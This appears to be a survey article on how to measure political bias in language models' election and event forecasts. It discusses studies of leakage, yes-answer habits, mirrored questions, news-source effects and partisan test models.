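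Researchers can also measure political skew in models' inputs and outputs. *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models* (2026) compares the political balance of US search results and model answers with how much people use different media, pre-election polls, and the 2020 election results. These benchmarks can differ. If left-leaning outlets have 60% of the audience in a state where Democrats get 50% of the vote, search results that reflect the audience will overrepresent the left compared with the electorate.

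### What refusals can hide

Claude 3 Haiku predicted Trump's popularity but refused to predict Harris's, citing an aim to avoid "making partisan predictions". GPT-4 and the offline version of Gemini 1.0 Pro gave no usable figures for either candidate.

The nine models that answered may have been unusually overconfident, so a typical model could lean less than they do. But other models' refusals can't explain the errors in these nine models' answers.

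Refusing to answer about only one candidate is more misleading. Suppose a model overrates both candidates' popularity by 10 points but answers only about Trump. The data would contain a 10-point error in Trump's favour and no matching error for his opponent, so the model would look biased towards Republicans. An evaluator should therefore compare the two candidates using only models that answered both questions.

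Many models also refused when Cen and colleagues asked who would win the election. The researchers tried to work out the models' hidden forecasts from their exit-poll predictions. Suppose a model predicts that 60% of Trump voters, 30% of Harris voters and 42% of all voters will say that crime was important to their vote. If *x* is Trump's share of the vote and there are only two candidates, then:

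60*x* + 30(1 − *x*) = 42

This gives *x* = 0.4, so the model's answers imply that Harris will win 60% to 40%.

The method did not produce a consistent forecast. A model's answers to one exit-poll question could imply a Harris win, while its answers to another implied a Trump win. The models may not have had a stable forecast, or they may have estimated each group's answers separately without making the numbers consistent. Either way, an evaluator can't reliably use this method to infer a missing forecast.

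### Forecasting each state's vote

*LLM Generated Distribution-Based Prediction of US Electoral Results, Part I* (Bradshaw, Miller and Warnick, 2024), published the day before the 2024 election, gave a forecast for every state. The researchers told a model to act as "an impartial election prediction machine" and give a candidate's vote share as a single whole number. They recorded the probability the model assigned to every possible number, not just the one it chose.

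They then calculated the probability that one candidate's vote share would exceed the other's. For example, if the model gives Harris a 60% chance of getting 50% of the vote and a 40% chance of getting 48%, and gives Trump a 100% chance of getting 49%, then Harris has a 60% chance of winning the state.

Combining the state forecasts gave Harris a 95% chance of winning the presidency and an average of 303 electoral votes to Trump's 235, but Trump won. Bradshaw and colleagues also found that models generally favoured Democrats in swing states but not in states safe for either party, a pattern that a small political lean would produce.

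The 95% figure exaggerates how confident the model was, because the calculation treats the states as independent. Suppose Harris has a 65% chance in each of seven swing states and needs four of them. Her chance of winning at least four is 80% if the states are independent, but 65% if the same candidate always wins all seven.

The model may also have forecast a Harris win because it mostly repeated the 2020 result, rather than because of a bias toward Democrats. It gave her 303 electoral votes, exactly the number that the states Joe Biden won in 2020 were worth in 2024. Bradshaw and colleagues note that GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, long before Harris became the candidate.

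The model was also asked about hypothetical contests between five Democrats and five Republicans in 2016, 2020 and 2024. It strongly favoured the Democrats, except when Trump was the Republican candidate in 2016, probably because its training data included his win that year. Its preference for Democrats in the other contests suggests that it wasn't only repeating the 2020 result. But most of these contests never took place, so those predictions can't be checked against results.

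### Simulated voters

*FlockVote* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) had a model play 1,000 voters in each of seven swing states instead of asking it for a forecast directly. Each voter had a state, race, sex, age, occupation, industry, education and religion, based on official statistics and a religious census. The model also read a summary of Trump's and Harris's positions on the economy, immigration and abortion. It then gave the probability that the voter would choose Trump, Harris or neither.

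The simulation predicted that Trump would win six of the seven states and that Harris would win Nevada by 0.17 points. Trump won all seven. But Zhou and colleagues call their choice of model "fortuitous", and tests with other models show why. The table gives Trump's lead over Harris in Georgia in percentage points, with negative numbers where Harris was ahead.

| Model | No policy information | Neutral summary | Summary that favoured Trump |
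|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Max, April 2024 (the main model) | −2.7 | +10.0 | +24.0 |
| Qwen-Max, September 2024 | −15.0 | −16.1 | −7.9 |
| GPT-4o | +3.8 | −7.8 | +0.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −6.2 | −1.8 | +4.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −14.5 | −4.7 | −3.8 |
| DeepSeek V2.5 | +7.5 | +1.6 | +10.4 |

Trump won Georgia by about 2 points. With the neutral summary, four of the six models put Harris ahead. The main model picked the right winner but overestimated Trump's lead by about 8 points, so naming winners correctly doesn't show that it was unbiased. The two versions of Qwen-Max, five months apart, differed by 26 points. In Pennsylvania, however, every model tested had Trump ahead.

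The simulations were also very sensitive to wording. Across eight versions of the policy summary, Harris's simulated support in Pennsylvania ranged from 36.2% to 58.6%. The order of the names in the answer format mattered too. One simulated voter, a woman over 75, had a 30% chance of voting for Trump and a 50% chance of voting for Harris when Trump's name came first. When Harris's name came first, the two figures swapped. As with the Political Compass Test, averaging the results from both orders would remove this error.

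With so much variation, the researchers' choices could determine the result. They simulated the 2020 election to test whether to include voters' education. Adding education corrected the predicted winner in Wisconsin, so they kept it. But it also lowered the predicted Republican share in Georgia from 45.4% to 41.9%, further from the actual 49.9%. A researcher who cared more about vote shares in Georgia might have left education out. The paper also appeared after the 2024 election, when the researchers knew which set-ups had produced the right winner.

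### Why past elections are a poor test

Evaluators can test models on past elections without waiting years for results, but those results may be in the models' training data. When Bradshaw and colleagues asked their model to "predict" the 2020 election, its state-level predictions were off by less than half a percentage point on average for each candidate. The model had almost certainly learned the results in training, so this accuracy probably doesn't reflect forecasting skill. An evaluator who used only the 2020 results would have concluded that the model had no political lean.

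Leakage can also be partial. A model may not remember a result exactly but still have a vague sense of who won. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, describe this with a simple equation:

leaked forecast = (1 − *w*) × honest forecast + *w* × result

The honest forecast is the one the model would have given without the leaked information, and the result is 1 or 0. The value of *w* ranges from 0, where the leak has no effect, to 1, where the model has memorised the answer. A partial leak can improve accuracy a lot, since a *w* of 0.5 halves the error and so reduces the squared error by 75%.

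By the same equation, leakage can hide political bias. It multiplies every signed error by 1 − *w*, so when *w* is 0.5, a 10-point lean looks like a 5-point lean.

Leakage can reverse the apparent bias if a model has memorized some results better than others. Suppose that, without leakage, a model would give the left a 60% chance in each of 100 races, and each side wins 50. The model overrates the left by 10 points on average. Suppose also that the right's wins were surprising and got far more news coverage, so that *w* is 0.5 for those races and 0 for the rest. The model will then give the left 30% in the races the left lost and 60% in the races it won. The average forecast is 45%, so the model appears to underrate the left by 5 points.

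Under Zhang and Stadie's equation, leakage improves accuracy most when an outcome was surprising and well covered in the training data. Political upsets often meet both conditions. Trump's 2016 victory, the exception in Bradshaw and colleagues' imaginary contests, is an obvious example.

Web searches can also leak outcomes, even if the evaluator allows only old pages, because the search engine's ranking can reflect later events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* gives the example of searching for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020. One of the top results explains how the Electoral College works, which would be an odd result without the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021.

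Questions written after an event can also give away their answers. In early 2023, few people would have thought to ask whether Joe Biden would withdraw from the presidential race in July 2024. A model that sees this question in a test could reasonably guess that something unusual happened.

### Can a model ignore what it knows?

Some researchers have tried to avoid leakage by telling models to ignore everything after a certain date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine models and 477 questions from Metaculus. Of these questions, 201 resolved during the period covered by all the models' training data. The other 276 resolved after that data ended, so it could not have included the answers.

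The researchers told the models to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023. This instruction removed only 48% of the difference in accuracy between the two sets of questions. If it had fully worked, the models would have been about equally accurate on both. It worked worst on politics and geopolitics, where it removed 33% of the difference, compared with 91% for business. The researchers suspect that heavily reported events, such as elections, are harder for models to ignore.

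The older questions weren't much easier. Metaculus users' early forecasts had Brier scores of 0.232 on the older set and 0.243 on the newer one, while the models averaged 0.11 and 0.24. On the same questions from the last three months of 2024, GPT-5.1, whose training data ended before then, scored 0.204, while DeepSeek V3.2, whose training data extended further, scored 0.136. On questions whose answers neither model could have known, DeepSeek V3.2 did slightly worse than GPT-5.1.

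A model's written reasoning doesn't reliably reveal whether it used forbidden information. In the models designed for step-by-step reasoning, 98.8% of explanations didn't mention such information, yet these models had a larger accuracy gap than the others. Some leaks were obvious, though. When asked whether a new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 100% and cited parliamentary votes it wasn't supposed to use.

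Another common check compares a model's accuracy before and after its training cutoff, on the theory that a drop indicates leakage. Zhang and Stadie show that this can give a false alarm. They scored five leading models on questions that all resolved at least 30 days after the models' cutoffs, so the models couldn't have memorised any of the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions, because their background knowledge was more up to date for events closer to the cutoff.

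Zhang and Stadie suggest two better ways to estimate how much leakage improves a model's accuracy. One is to look for a sudden jump in error exactly at the cutoff, since background knowledge should go out of date gradually while memorised answers stop abruptly. The other is to compare the model with a similar one whose training ended before any of the events. Someone studying political bias would need to adapt both methods to measure signed errors instead of accuracy.

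A simpler solution is to record forecasts before the events happen. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* recommends either this or using only questions that resolved after every model's cutoff. Recording forecasts in advance is safer because it doesn't rely on published cutoff dates, which are often approximate.

### Larger tests on resolved questions

In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) ran a larger test, giving six Claude and Qwen models 3,000 resolved questions from Polymarket and no access to news or prices. About half of the questions resolved after June 30, 2025, a cutoff chosen to keep the answers out of the models' training data. Only 64 of those later questions were about politics.

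The models' Brier scores on these political questions ranged from 0.165 to 0.220. The researchers didn't code the outcomes by political side, so it is unknown which side, if any, the errors favored. Even if they had, 64 independent toss-ups would be enough to reliably detect only a bias of about 17.5 points or more.

The June 2025 boundary may also be too early. The paper lists later training cutoffs for three of the four Claude models, including January 2026 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Leakage might explain why Sonnet 4.6 had the best score on politics. But it gave usable answers to only 48 of the 64 questions, and those may have been easier than the rest.

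### Ten chatbots and the 2026 midterms

In *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*, Wheeler (2026) asked ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and several Chinese models, which party would win the House and the Senate and how many governors each party would have. This was two weeks before the 2026 midterms. When Wheeler told them to first read the polls, the betting markets and the forecast on Wheeler's own website, all ten predicted that Democrats would win both chambers. Without these sources, six of the ten predicted that Republicans would keep the Senate.

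Democrats won both chambers, so all ten chatbots were right when they could read other people's forecasts. But this is weak evidence of the chatbots' own judgement. Wheeler calls the result "one opinion in ten costumes", because they were all reading the same few websites.

The six wrong answers don't show a Republican lean either. Without current polls, the chatbots may have relied on older information, and the Senate had looked much closer earlier in the year. Morris calculates that from late May to Election Day, Democrats' average chance was 52% on Polymarket and 51% on Kalshi. In an informal poll by the AI company Opper, online by July 2026, models also predicted a Democratic House and a Republican Senate. Grok 4.3 changed its answer after reading the other models' arguments, so chatbots may sometimes agree just because one has copied another.

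Wheeler also asked for a winner instead of a probability. A model that gave Democrats a 49% chance of taking the Senate and one that gave them 5% would both have answered "Republicans", but their Brier scores would have been 0.26 and 0.90.

Wheeler's trial is only an informal illustration, with one answer from each chatbot to each question. But it shows that models can favour different parties and still make the same forecast. When Convovo forced GPT and Grok to recommend candidates, they nearly always chose opposite parties. In Wheeler's trial, ChatGPT and Grok both predicted a Democratic Congress after reading the polls, though the two tests may have used different versions of the models.

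No published study seems to score chatbots' midterm forecasts for political direction. Morris's comparison covers statistical models, expert race ratings and prediction markets. But researchers did save what chatbots said before the election. Voting Monitor's *2026 Senate Toss-Ups* describes a project that put voters' questions to AI products every day and had collected 274,931 answers by early November. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) says another archive, the LLM Election Observatory, includes the question of which party would win the Senate.

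Researchers could still score these answers, because the chatbots gave them before anyone knew the results. But many don't contain probabilities, so someone would have to decide whether "slightly favoured" means 52% or 60%, preferably without knowing which party the answer was about.

They would also need to know what information each chatbot had about its user. Hagar gave six models the same questions and search results but changed the notes they had about the user. A note that the user was a Republican, or distrusted mainstream media, made the models cite more right-leaning sources. A note that the user preferred a particular publisher made them 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to include it among their first three sources. Hagar measured citations, not forecasts, but a chatbot that uses different sources for different users could also give them different odds.

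## Experiments that change the news supplied or reverse the question

Researchers can learn about a model's forecasts without waiting for hundreds of results by changing one part of the prompt and seeing whether the probability changes. In one experiment, models rated Russian advances in Ukraine as slightly more likely when they were given English-language sources about the war. In other experiments, researchers asked models for the probability of an event and then of its opposite, and the two answers often didn't add up to 100%. Both methods detect real effects, but rare events, general optimism or a tendency to answer yes can produce the same figures as a political lean.

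### Forecasting the war with different sources

*Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* covers 111 Polymarket questions about Ukraine from January 2025 to January 2026. Of these, 65 asked whether one side would control a particular place by a deadline, and 46 were about diplomacy, such as negotiations and sanctions. The researchers picked about eight dates in the life of each market, asked four models for forecasts, and compared them with the market's price between six hours and seven days later. They collected about 93,000 predictions at five levels of information:

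| Level | What the model received |
|---|---|
| Price only | A description of the market and its current price |
| Chart | The same, plus a chart of past prices |
| News | A description, the current price and English-language news |
| All English sources | A description, the current price, the chart, English-language news, a war map and traders' comments |
| English and Ukrainian sources | All of the above, plus Ukrainian military sources |

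The English-language collection had 16,457 articles, 89% of them from Western media. The Ukrainian material included 47,009 posts from 16 Telegram channels, mostly run by soldiers, journalists and analysts.

The models always had access to the current market price because the aim was to measure how far the reading material moved their forecasts away from it. An ordinary test of bias would hide the price.

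The next table shows how many percentage points the models' forecasts of Russian capture were above the market price seven days later. It leaves out the fourth model, which served as a control.

| Model | Price only | All English sources | English and Ukrainian sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +1.8 | +2.3 | +2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.0 | +3.4 | +3.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | +3.2 | +4.6 | +4.3 |
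| Average | +2.0 | +3.4 | +3.2 |

The rise from 2.0 to 3.4 is the study's most solid result. The models, questions and dates were the same, so the added material must have caused it. The later price also cancels out of the comparison. The rise was statistically significant for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini, but not for Flash.

It's less clear which material was responsible, because the researchers added the chart, news, map and comments together. When Gemini 2.5 Pro was given only the price, its average error was 3.5% larger than that of a forecast of no change. The error was 5.9% larger than that baseline when the researchers added only news, and 15.5% larger when they added all the English sources. News may therefore explain only part of the increase in error, though none of these changes in accuracy was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

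The Ukrainian sources lowered the average lean by only about 0.2 points, and the improvement wasn't significant when the researchers treated each market as one observation. The channels they chose also all presented the Ukrainian side. Text from one side of a war might lower a model's estimate of the other side's chances whether or not it was more accurate. The same sources made Flash's and Pro's diplomacy forecasts about 6% less accurate.

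### Errors against prices and errors against events

The researchers also compared Polymarket's prices with what actually happened, and found that traders had overrated the chance of capture by 3.5 points on average. They describe the models' 3.4-point lean as nearly matching the market's, but the two figures use different reference points:

| Figure | Whose forecast | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
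| +3.5 | Polymarket's | Events |
| +2.0 | The models', with only the price | Polymarket's price seven days later |
| +3.4 | The models', with all English sources | Polymarket's price seven days later |

To compare the models with events, we have to add the market's error to the models' gap from the market. If the market overrated capture by 3.5 points and the models were 3.4 points above the market, the models overrated capture by 6.9 points. When given only the price, they were 2.0 points above the market, so they overrated capture by 5.5. These sums are rough, because the market's own error probably shrank during the seven days. But they show that a 2.0-point lean doesn't make the models more accurate than the market, although the researchers suggest that it does. Elsewhere, the researchers note that the models' distortion relative to reality is probably larger than their figures indicate.

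The market's 3.5-point error is uncertain because only 3 of the 65 territorial questions resolved "yes". If every market counted equally, the error would equal about 2.3 questions, so two more captures would have removed most of it. A single wrongly settled question could also matter, as when someone's edit to a map allowed the Myrnohrad bet to pay out. The researchers calculated the error's statistical significance from 382 observations, although observations from the same market share one result.

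Whatever its cause, the lean was a small part of the models' error against market prices, with squared bias making up only 2 to 9% of their average squared error. For a model with a 3.4-point lean, a 9% share would imply a typical miss of about 11 points, and a 2% share about 24 points. Removing the lean would therefore make the forecasts only slightly more accurate, but the lean could still matter to someone who relied on many of them.

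### Why most upward shifts were wrong

When the English sources raised a model's estimate of the chance of capture, the shift was in the wrong direction 64 to 72% of the time. The researchers compare this rate with 50%, which assumes that prices were equally likely to rise or fall, and conclude that the sources are misleading.

But prices for rare events usually fall, even when they are fair. Suppose Russia has a 2% chance of capturing a town each week and ten weeks remain. The fair price is about 18.3%. If the town holds out for a week, the fair price falls to about 16.6%, and if Russia captures it, the price jumps to 100%. The price is right on average but falls 98% of the time, so a model that raised its estimates at random would nearly always be wrong about the direction.

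The better comparison is with how often prices fell overall. If they fell 70% of the time, a 70% failure rate for upward shifts would mean that the added material contained no useful information about when prices would rise, rather than that it was misleading. The researchers also found that all three models beat a forecast of no change if one ignores their upward predictions. That is weak evidence of slanted sources, because ignoring upward predictions tends to help when most prices are falling.

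Falling prices may also have created part of the models' original lean. When prices are falling, a model that just repeats today's price as its forecast for next week will usually be too high. This fits how the lean grew over time. When the models saw only the price, their forecasts were 0.3 points below the market price six hours later and 2.0 points above the price seven days later. Falling prices can't explain the 1.4 points that the English sources added, because the researchers compared both sets of forecasts with the same later prices.

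The results on diplomatic questions offer some support for the researchers' view. English sources didn't make those forecasts worse, and they slightly improved Flash's, so the problem may be specific to reporting about territory. But the two kinds of question may also have had different base rates.

### How caution can look pro-Russian

A cautious forecaster avoids very low probabilities. Suppose Russia has a 5% chance of capturing each of 65 places, and a model never gives an event less than 8%. The model will overrate Russia's chances by 3 points on every question, which is about the size of the leans in the Ukraine study. If the questions were about equally unlikely Ukrainian advances, the same model would overrate Ukraine's chances by 3 points.

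This problem also arises outside war. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a sample of 200 market questions, of which only 12% resolved "yes". In most sets like this, a cautious model will overestimate the probability of the named events, and so will seem to favour whichever side those events would help.

News can have a similar effect. Lu and Zhang (*The Corroboration Illusion*, 2026) found that real news articles raised a small Qwen model's average forecast from 33% to 49% on 500 questions, though only 15% of them resolved "yes". The questions covered many subjects, so some of the shift towards Russian capture may come from a general tendency to treat news about an event as evidence that it will happen.

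Karkar and Chopra (2026) found in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* that news can improve or worsen a model's forecasts. One model correctly predicted that US tariffs on China would not exceed 150% by the end of June 2025, then changed its answer after reading headlines that they were likely to reach 150%. On 25 political questions, news improved GPT-5's Brier score from 0.21 to 0.18 and worsened Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 0.22 to 0.26.

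The Ukraine study tried to check for wording effects by also asking whether Russia would *fail* to capture each place. If a model raises the probability of any event a question names, it will favour Russia in the original version and Ukraine in the reversed one. But reversing the question can't detect caution, a tendency to avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%. If the true chance of capture is 5%, a model that gives capture 8% and failure 92% is consistent, but it overrates Russia by 3 points in both versions.

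The check doesn't fully rule out a wording effect either, because the researchers don't report the average lean on the reversed questions. They mainly report the control model's contradictory answers, where one kind of contradiction was 47 times as common as the other. In the common kind, the model apparently lowered its estimate of whichever outcome the question named, capture or failure. A habit of saying yes would have raised those estimates, so it probably didn't cause the control model's lean. But the contradictions also mean that the wording could reverse the direction of a forecast, and the figure doesn't cover the other three models.

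A better test would include equal numbers of unlikely Russian and Ukrainian advances with similar market prices. If a model overrated the chances of both kinds of advance by the same amount, the cause would be caution. If it overrated the chances of Russian advances and underrated those of Ukrainian ones, caution couldn't explain it.

### The control model that already knew the results

The fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had training data that included the period after the markets resolved. When it was given only the price, its lean was 0.35 points, and its average error was 10.4% smaller than the error from forecasting no change. Yet when the English sources raised its estimate of capture, the shift was wrong 72% of the time, similar to the other models' shifts.

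The researchers blame the sources rather than a lack of information, because a model that already had the answers made no fewer errors. But if prices mostly fell, upward shifts would usually be wrong for any model. The English sources also barely affected the control model's overall accuracy. Its average error was still 9.4% smaller than that of a no-change forecast.

The control model was not confident of every result either. One market asked whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before June. The other three models gave this a 91 to 95% chance, reasoning that a head of state would wear one to the pope's funeral. Their reasoning left out that his military-style clothing was a deliberate wartime statement. The control model gave 33%, which was much better but still far from certain.

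*Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* concludes that the distortion comes mainly from the sources rather than the models. The experiment supports a narrower claim, that these English sources raised the models' estimates of Russian capture. On average, 2.0 of the 3.4 points were already present when the models had only the price. The researchers attribute this part to English-language training data, which is plausible, but they didn't test models with different training data.

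The effect of the sources also depended on the model. The same material moved Pro's forecasts by 2.4 points but Flash's by only 0.5, although the researchers say the two models share training data.

Across 444 of the models' explanations, the phrase "advance into" appeared 77 times near Russia and never near Ukraine. The researchers cite this language as further evidence of slant, but an accurate account of Russian attempts to capture towns would also describe Russian advances more often.

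### OptimismBench's mirrored questions

When a model is asked for the probability of an outcome and, in a second question, the probability of its opposite, the two answers should add up to 100%. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) used this rule to test language models' forecasts, but measured only the size of the discrepancy. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) also records its direction.

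They wrote 60 short scenarios about subjects such as exams, businesses, health habits and public policies. For each one, they asked 16 models for the chance of success and the chance of failure, and calculated:

Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

For example, GPT-5.4 gave a student a 72% chance of passing an exam and a 20% chance of not passing. Its Skew on this scenario was 72 − (100 − 20) = −8. Cho and Koshiyama call a positive average Skew optimistic and a negative one pessimistic.

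By this measure, 14 of the 16 models were optimistic, with average Skews from +4.2 to +16.6. Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) were the exceptions. When the researchers stated the probability in the scenario, such as a 25% acceptance rate, the models repeated it correctly and the Skew was zero, so the discrepancies came from how the models estimated unknown probabilities, not from difficulty with subtraction.

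### Skew measures something other than optimism

The formula equals P(success) + P(failure) − 100, so it treats success and failure identically. A model that gives both outcomes 60% gets a Skew of +20, although it doesn't favour success. Cho and Koshiyama's opening example, in which a model gives a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure, has a Skew of −15, which is pessimism by their definition.

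Suppose a model's underlying estimate for success is *s* percent, but it adds *h* percentage points to any event that a question names. It will answer *s* + *h* for success and 100 − *s* + *h* for failure. Its Skew is then 2*h* whatever the value of *s*, so in this simple case Skew measures only the model's tendency to say yes.

To estimate *s*, we can average the model's answer about success with 100 minus its answer about failure. The last column of this table does so for the six models whose answers Cho and Koshiyama break down:

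| Model | Average P(success) | Average P(failure) | Skew | Estimate of *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3% | 55.8% | +13.1 | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2% | 55.5% | +9.7 | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8% | 56.4% | +6.1 | 47% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8% | 51.2% | +5.0 | 51% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1% | 55.6% | +3.8 | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4% | 48.9% | −7.7 | 47% |

Cho and Koshiyama class Haiku as optimistic, although it rated failure more likely than success. After averaging, its estimates were no more hopeful than those of Sonnet, which they class as pessimistic. They acknowledge that GPT-5.4-mini's score comes from inflating both answers, but still class it as optimistic. Because they invented the scenarios, no real outcomes can show which estimates were too high.

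Other research supports the idea that models habitually favor yes or no. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked six models whether particular scientific advances would happen. GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3, which also had positive Skews in OptimismBench, tended to say yes. DeepSeek R1 was fairly balanced, and the other three tended to say no. Outside forecasting, Braun (2025) found in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* that asking questions in a yes-or-no format changed models' answers in English, German and Polish.

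### How training changes the habit

Cho and Koshiyama compared 11 chat models with their base models to find out where the skew comes from. The two models in each pair shared the same design and initial training, so the difference came from post-training, the later stage that turns a base model into a chatbot.

Post-training lowered the Skew of all five Qwen models by 6 to 16 points and raised it for all four Llama models by 15 to 41 points. In some models the Skew changed sign, going from −6.4 to +18.7 in Llama 3.2 3B and from +0.4 to −15.5 in Qwen3 4B. The Llama results are less certain for the two larger base models, which gave usable answers only about 60% of the time.

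This is good evidence that post-training can change the habit, but it doesn't show which part of post-training does so. Cho and Koshiyama suggest that Meta's emphasis on helpfulness may have made Llama more positive, but they haven't tested this. This matters to evaluators because an update could change a model's apparent political lean even if the developer did nothing to its politics.

The results also depend on how researchers read a model's answers. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), one Qwen model's paired answers added up to about 26 points too little when researchers used the probability that its first word would be "yes", and about 5 points too much when they asked it to write down a probability. Evaluators who compare models should therefore read all their forecasts in the same way.

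### When a habit looks like partisanship

Consider a race that really is a toss-up, and four models that an evaluator asks about each candidate separately:

| Model | Chance given to the Democrat | Chance given to the Republican | Skew | Democrat's average chance across both wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| Yes-habit only | 55% | 55% | +10 | 50% |
| Democratic lean only | 60% | 40% | 0 | 60% |
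| Both | 65% | 45% | +10 | 60% |

A habit of answering yes favours whichever candidate the question names. The last column removes this effect, leaving only the political lean. Naming each party in a random half of the races would also remove the effect on average, but asking both versions of every question lets the evaluator measure the habit as well.

A tendency to answer no can mislead in the same way. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) had nine models vote on 48 real Swiss referendums. Two models voted no on 83 to 94% of them, at similar rates for progressive and conservative proposals. If nearly all the proposals had been progressive, these two models would have looked conservative.

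These habits can be large on real forecasting questions. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1, with web search, on ForecastBench questions and their opposites. The probabilities for a question and its opposite should add up to 100%, but on 243 questions from prediction markets they missed by a root-mean-square average of about 28 points (the square root of 0.077). A few flat contradictions could account for much of this, because squaring gives large gaps extra weight. Squaring also hides whether the answers usually added up to more or less than 100%, so the figure can't show a habit of favoring yes.

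Optimism is harder to correct for than a tendency to answer yes. Good economic news usually helps the president's party, so a model that always overrates the chance of good news by 5 percentage points will seem to favour whichever party holds the presidency. Reversing the wording doesn't help, because the model can consistently give a 55% chance that unemployment will fall and a 45% chance that it won't. The evaluator needs questions about places or periods where each party is in power, such as the economies of states with Democratic and Republican governors.

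Optimism about new policies can cause a similar problem. OptimismBench's policy scenarios include congestion charges, wetland restoration and subsidies for home insulation, which tend to be more popular on the left. A model that predicts success for most new programmes would look left-leaning on these questions, even if its forecasts for tax cuts or charter schools were just as optimistic.

### Consistent answers can still be biased

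The "Democratic lean only" model in the table has a Skew of zero but overrates the Democrat by 10 points. A larger lean could also go undetected. A model that gives Democrats 70% and Republicans 30% is consistent, because 70 − (100 − 30) = 0, but if the true odds are even, it overrates Democrats by 20 points. Mirrored questions can't detect this lean because they only compare the model's answers with each other.

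Imel and Qi (2026) note in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* that consistent answers can still be inaccurate, since a model that answers 50% to everything is always consistent. In a simulation, they found that a small Qwen model's answers to a question and its reverse added up to 118% on average. Averaging across the two wordings made the answers consistent, but in the final round of their main experiment, the average outperformed the better of the two wordings for only one of three models.

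Yuan and colleagues found that making GPT-5.1's related answers consistent with each other improved its Brier score by only 2.8%. Consistency alone isn't enough to tell which of two conflicting answers is closer to the truth. When they trained another model to examine the reasoning behind the answers as well, the score improved by 9.3%.

Evaluators should ask mirrored questions, average the forecasts to remove wording effects, and compare the averages with results or a reference forecast. A large Skew is a reason to distrust forecasts from a single wording, but a Skew of zero is not evidence that a model is politically neutral.

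### Testing models made partisan on purpose

The most direct way to check whether a forecasting test works is to run it on models with a known political lean. No published experiment appears to have scored the forecasts of deliberately partisan models. Debevc and colleagues gave models political roles, and Rozado's comparison included two models that a developer had trained to be left-wing or right-wing, but neither study collected forecasts.

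Researchers can make such models. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a pattern in Llama 3.1 8B's internal calculations that distinguishes Republican from Democratic text. Strengthening or removing this pattern while the model was writing shifted its output. A simpler method is to tell the model its user's ideology, which shifted the political answers of every model tested in *Framing the Narrative* (2026).

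The closest evidence on beliefs comes from *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025), in which models played Democrats and Republicans. Like many real partisans, the models overestimated how willing their opponents are to break democratic rules. This suggests that a partisan role can change a model's estimates of facts as well as its opinions. But the study tested beliefs about how opponents think rather than forecasts of events. The voters that Zhou and colleagues simulated did not predict who would win either.

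Models without such roles may behave differently. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) repeated four studies of how people reason towards political conclusions they prefer, and the models did not show the human pattern. A model with partisan opinions therefore may not make partisan forecasts.

The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could make a Democratic and a Republican version of one model and give both the same mirrored questions, without market prices. They wouldn't have to wait for the events, because the outcomes are the same for both versions and cancel out in the comparison. If the gap between the forecasts varied by about 10 points from question to question, about 22 independent questions would be enough to reliably detect an average gap of 6 points. Researchers should also include a version trained on the same amount of non-political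 text, since Kamal and colleagues found that even such text can change a model's answers to political questions.

If the Democratic version gave Democrats better chances, that would show that a value lean can spread to forecasts and that the test can detect it. If the test showed no gap, the training might have changed the model's opinions but not its forecasts, or the test might have missed a real difference. The researchers could distinguish these by telling another copy to add 5 points to every Democrat's chances and checking whether the test finds a lean of about that size.

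It would be better to create the partisan versions by training than by asking a model to play a party supporter. A model playing a loyal Republican might predict a Republican win because it is imitating what supporters say in public, even if it would give much lower odds when asked for its own forecast.
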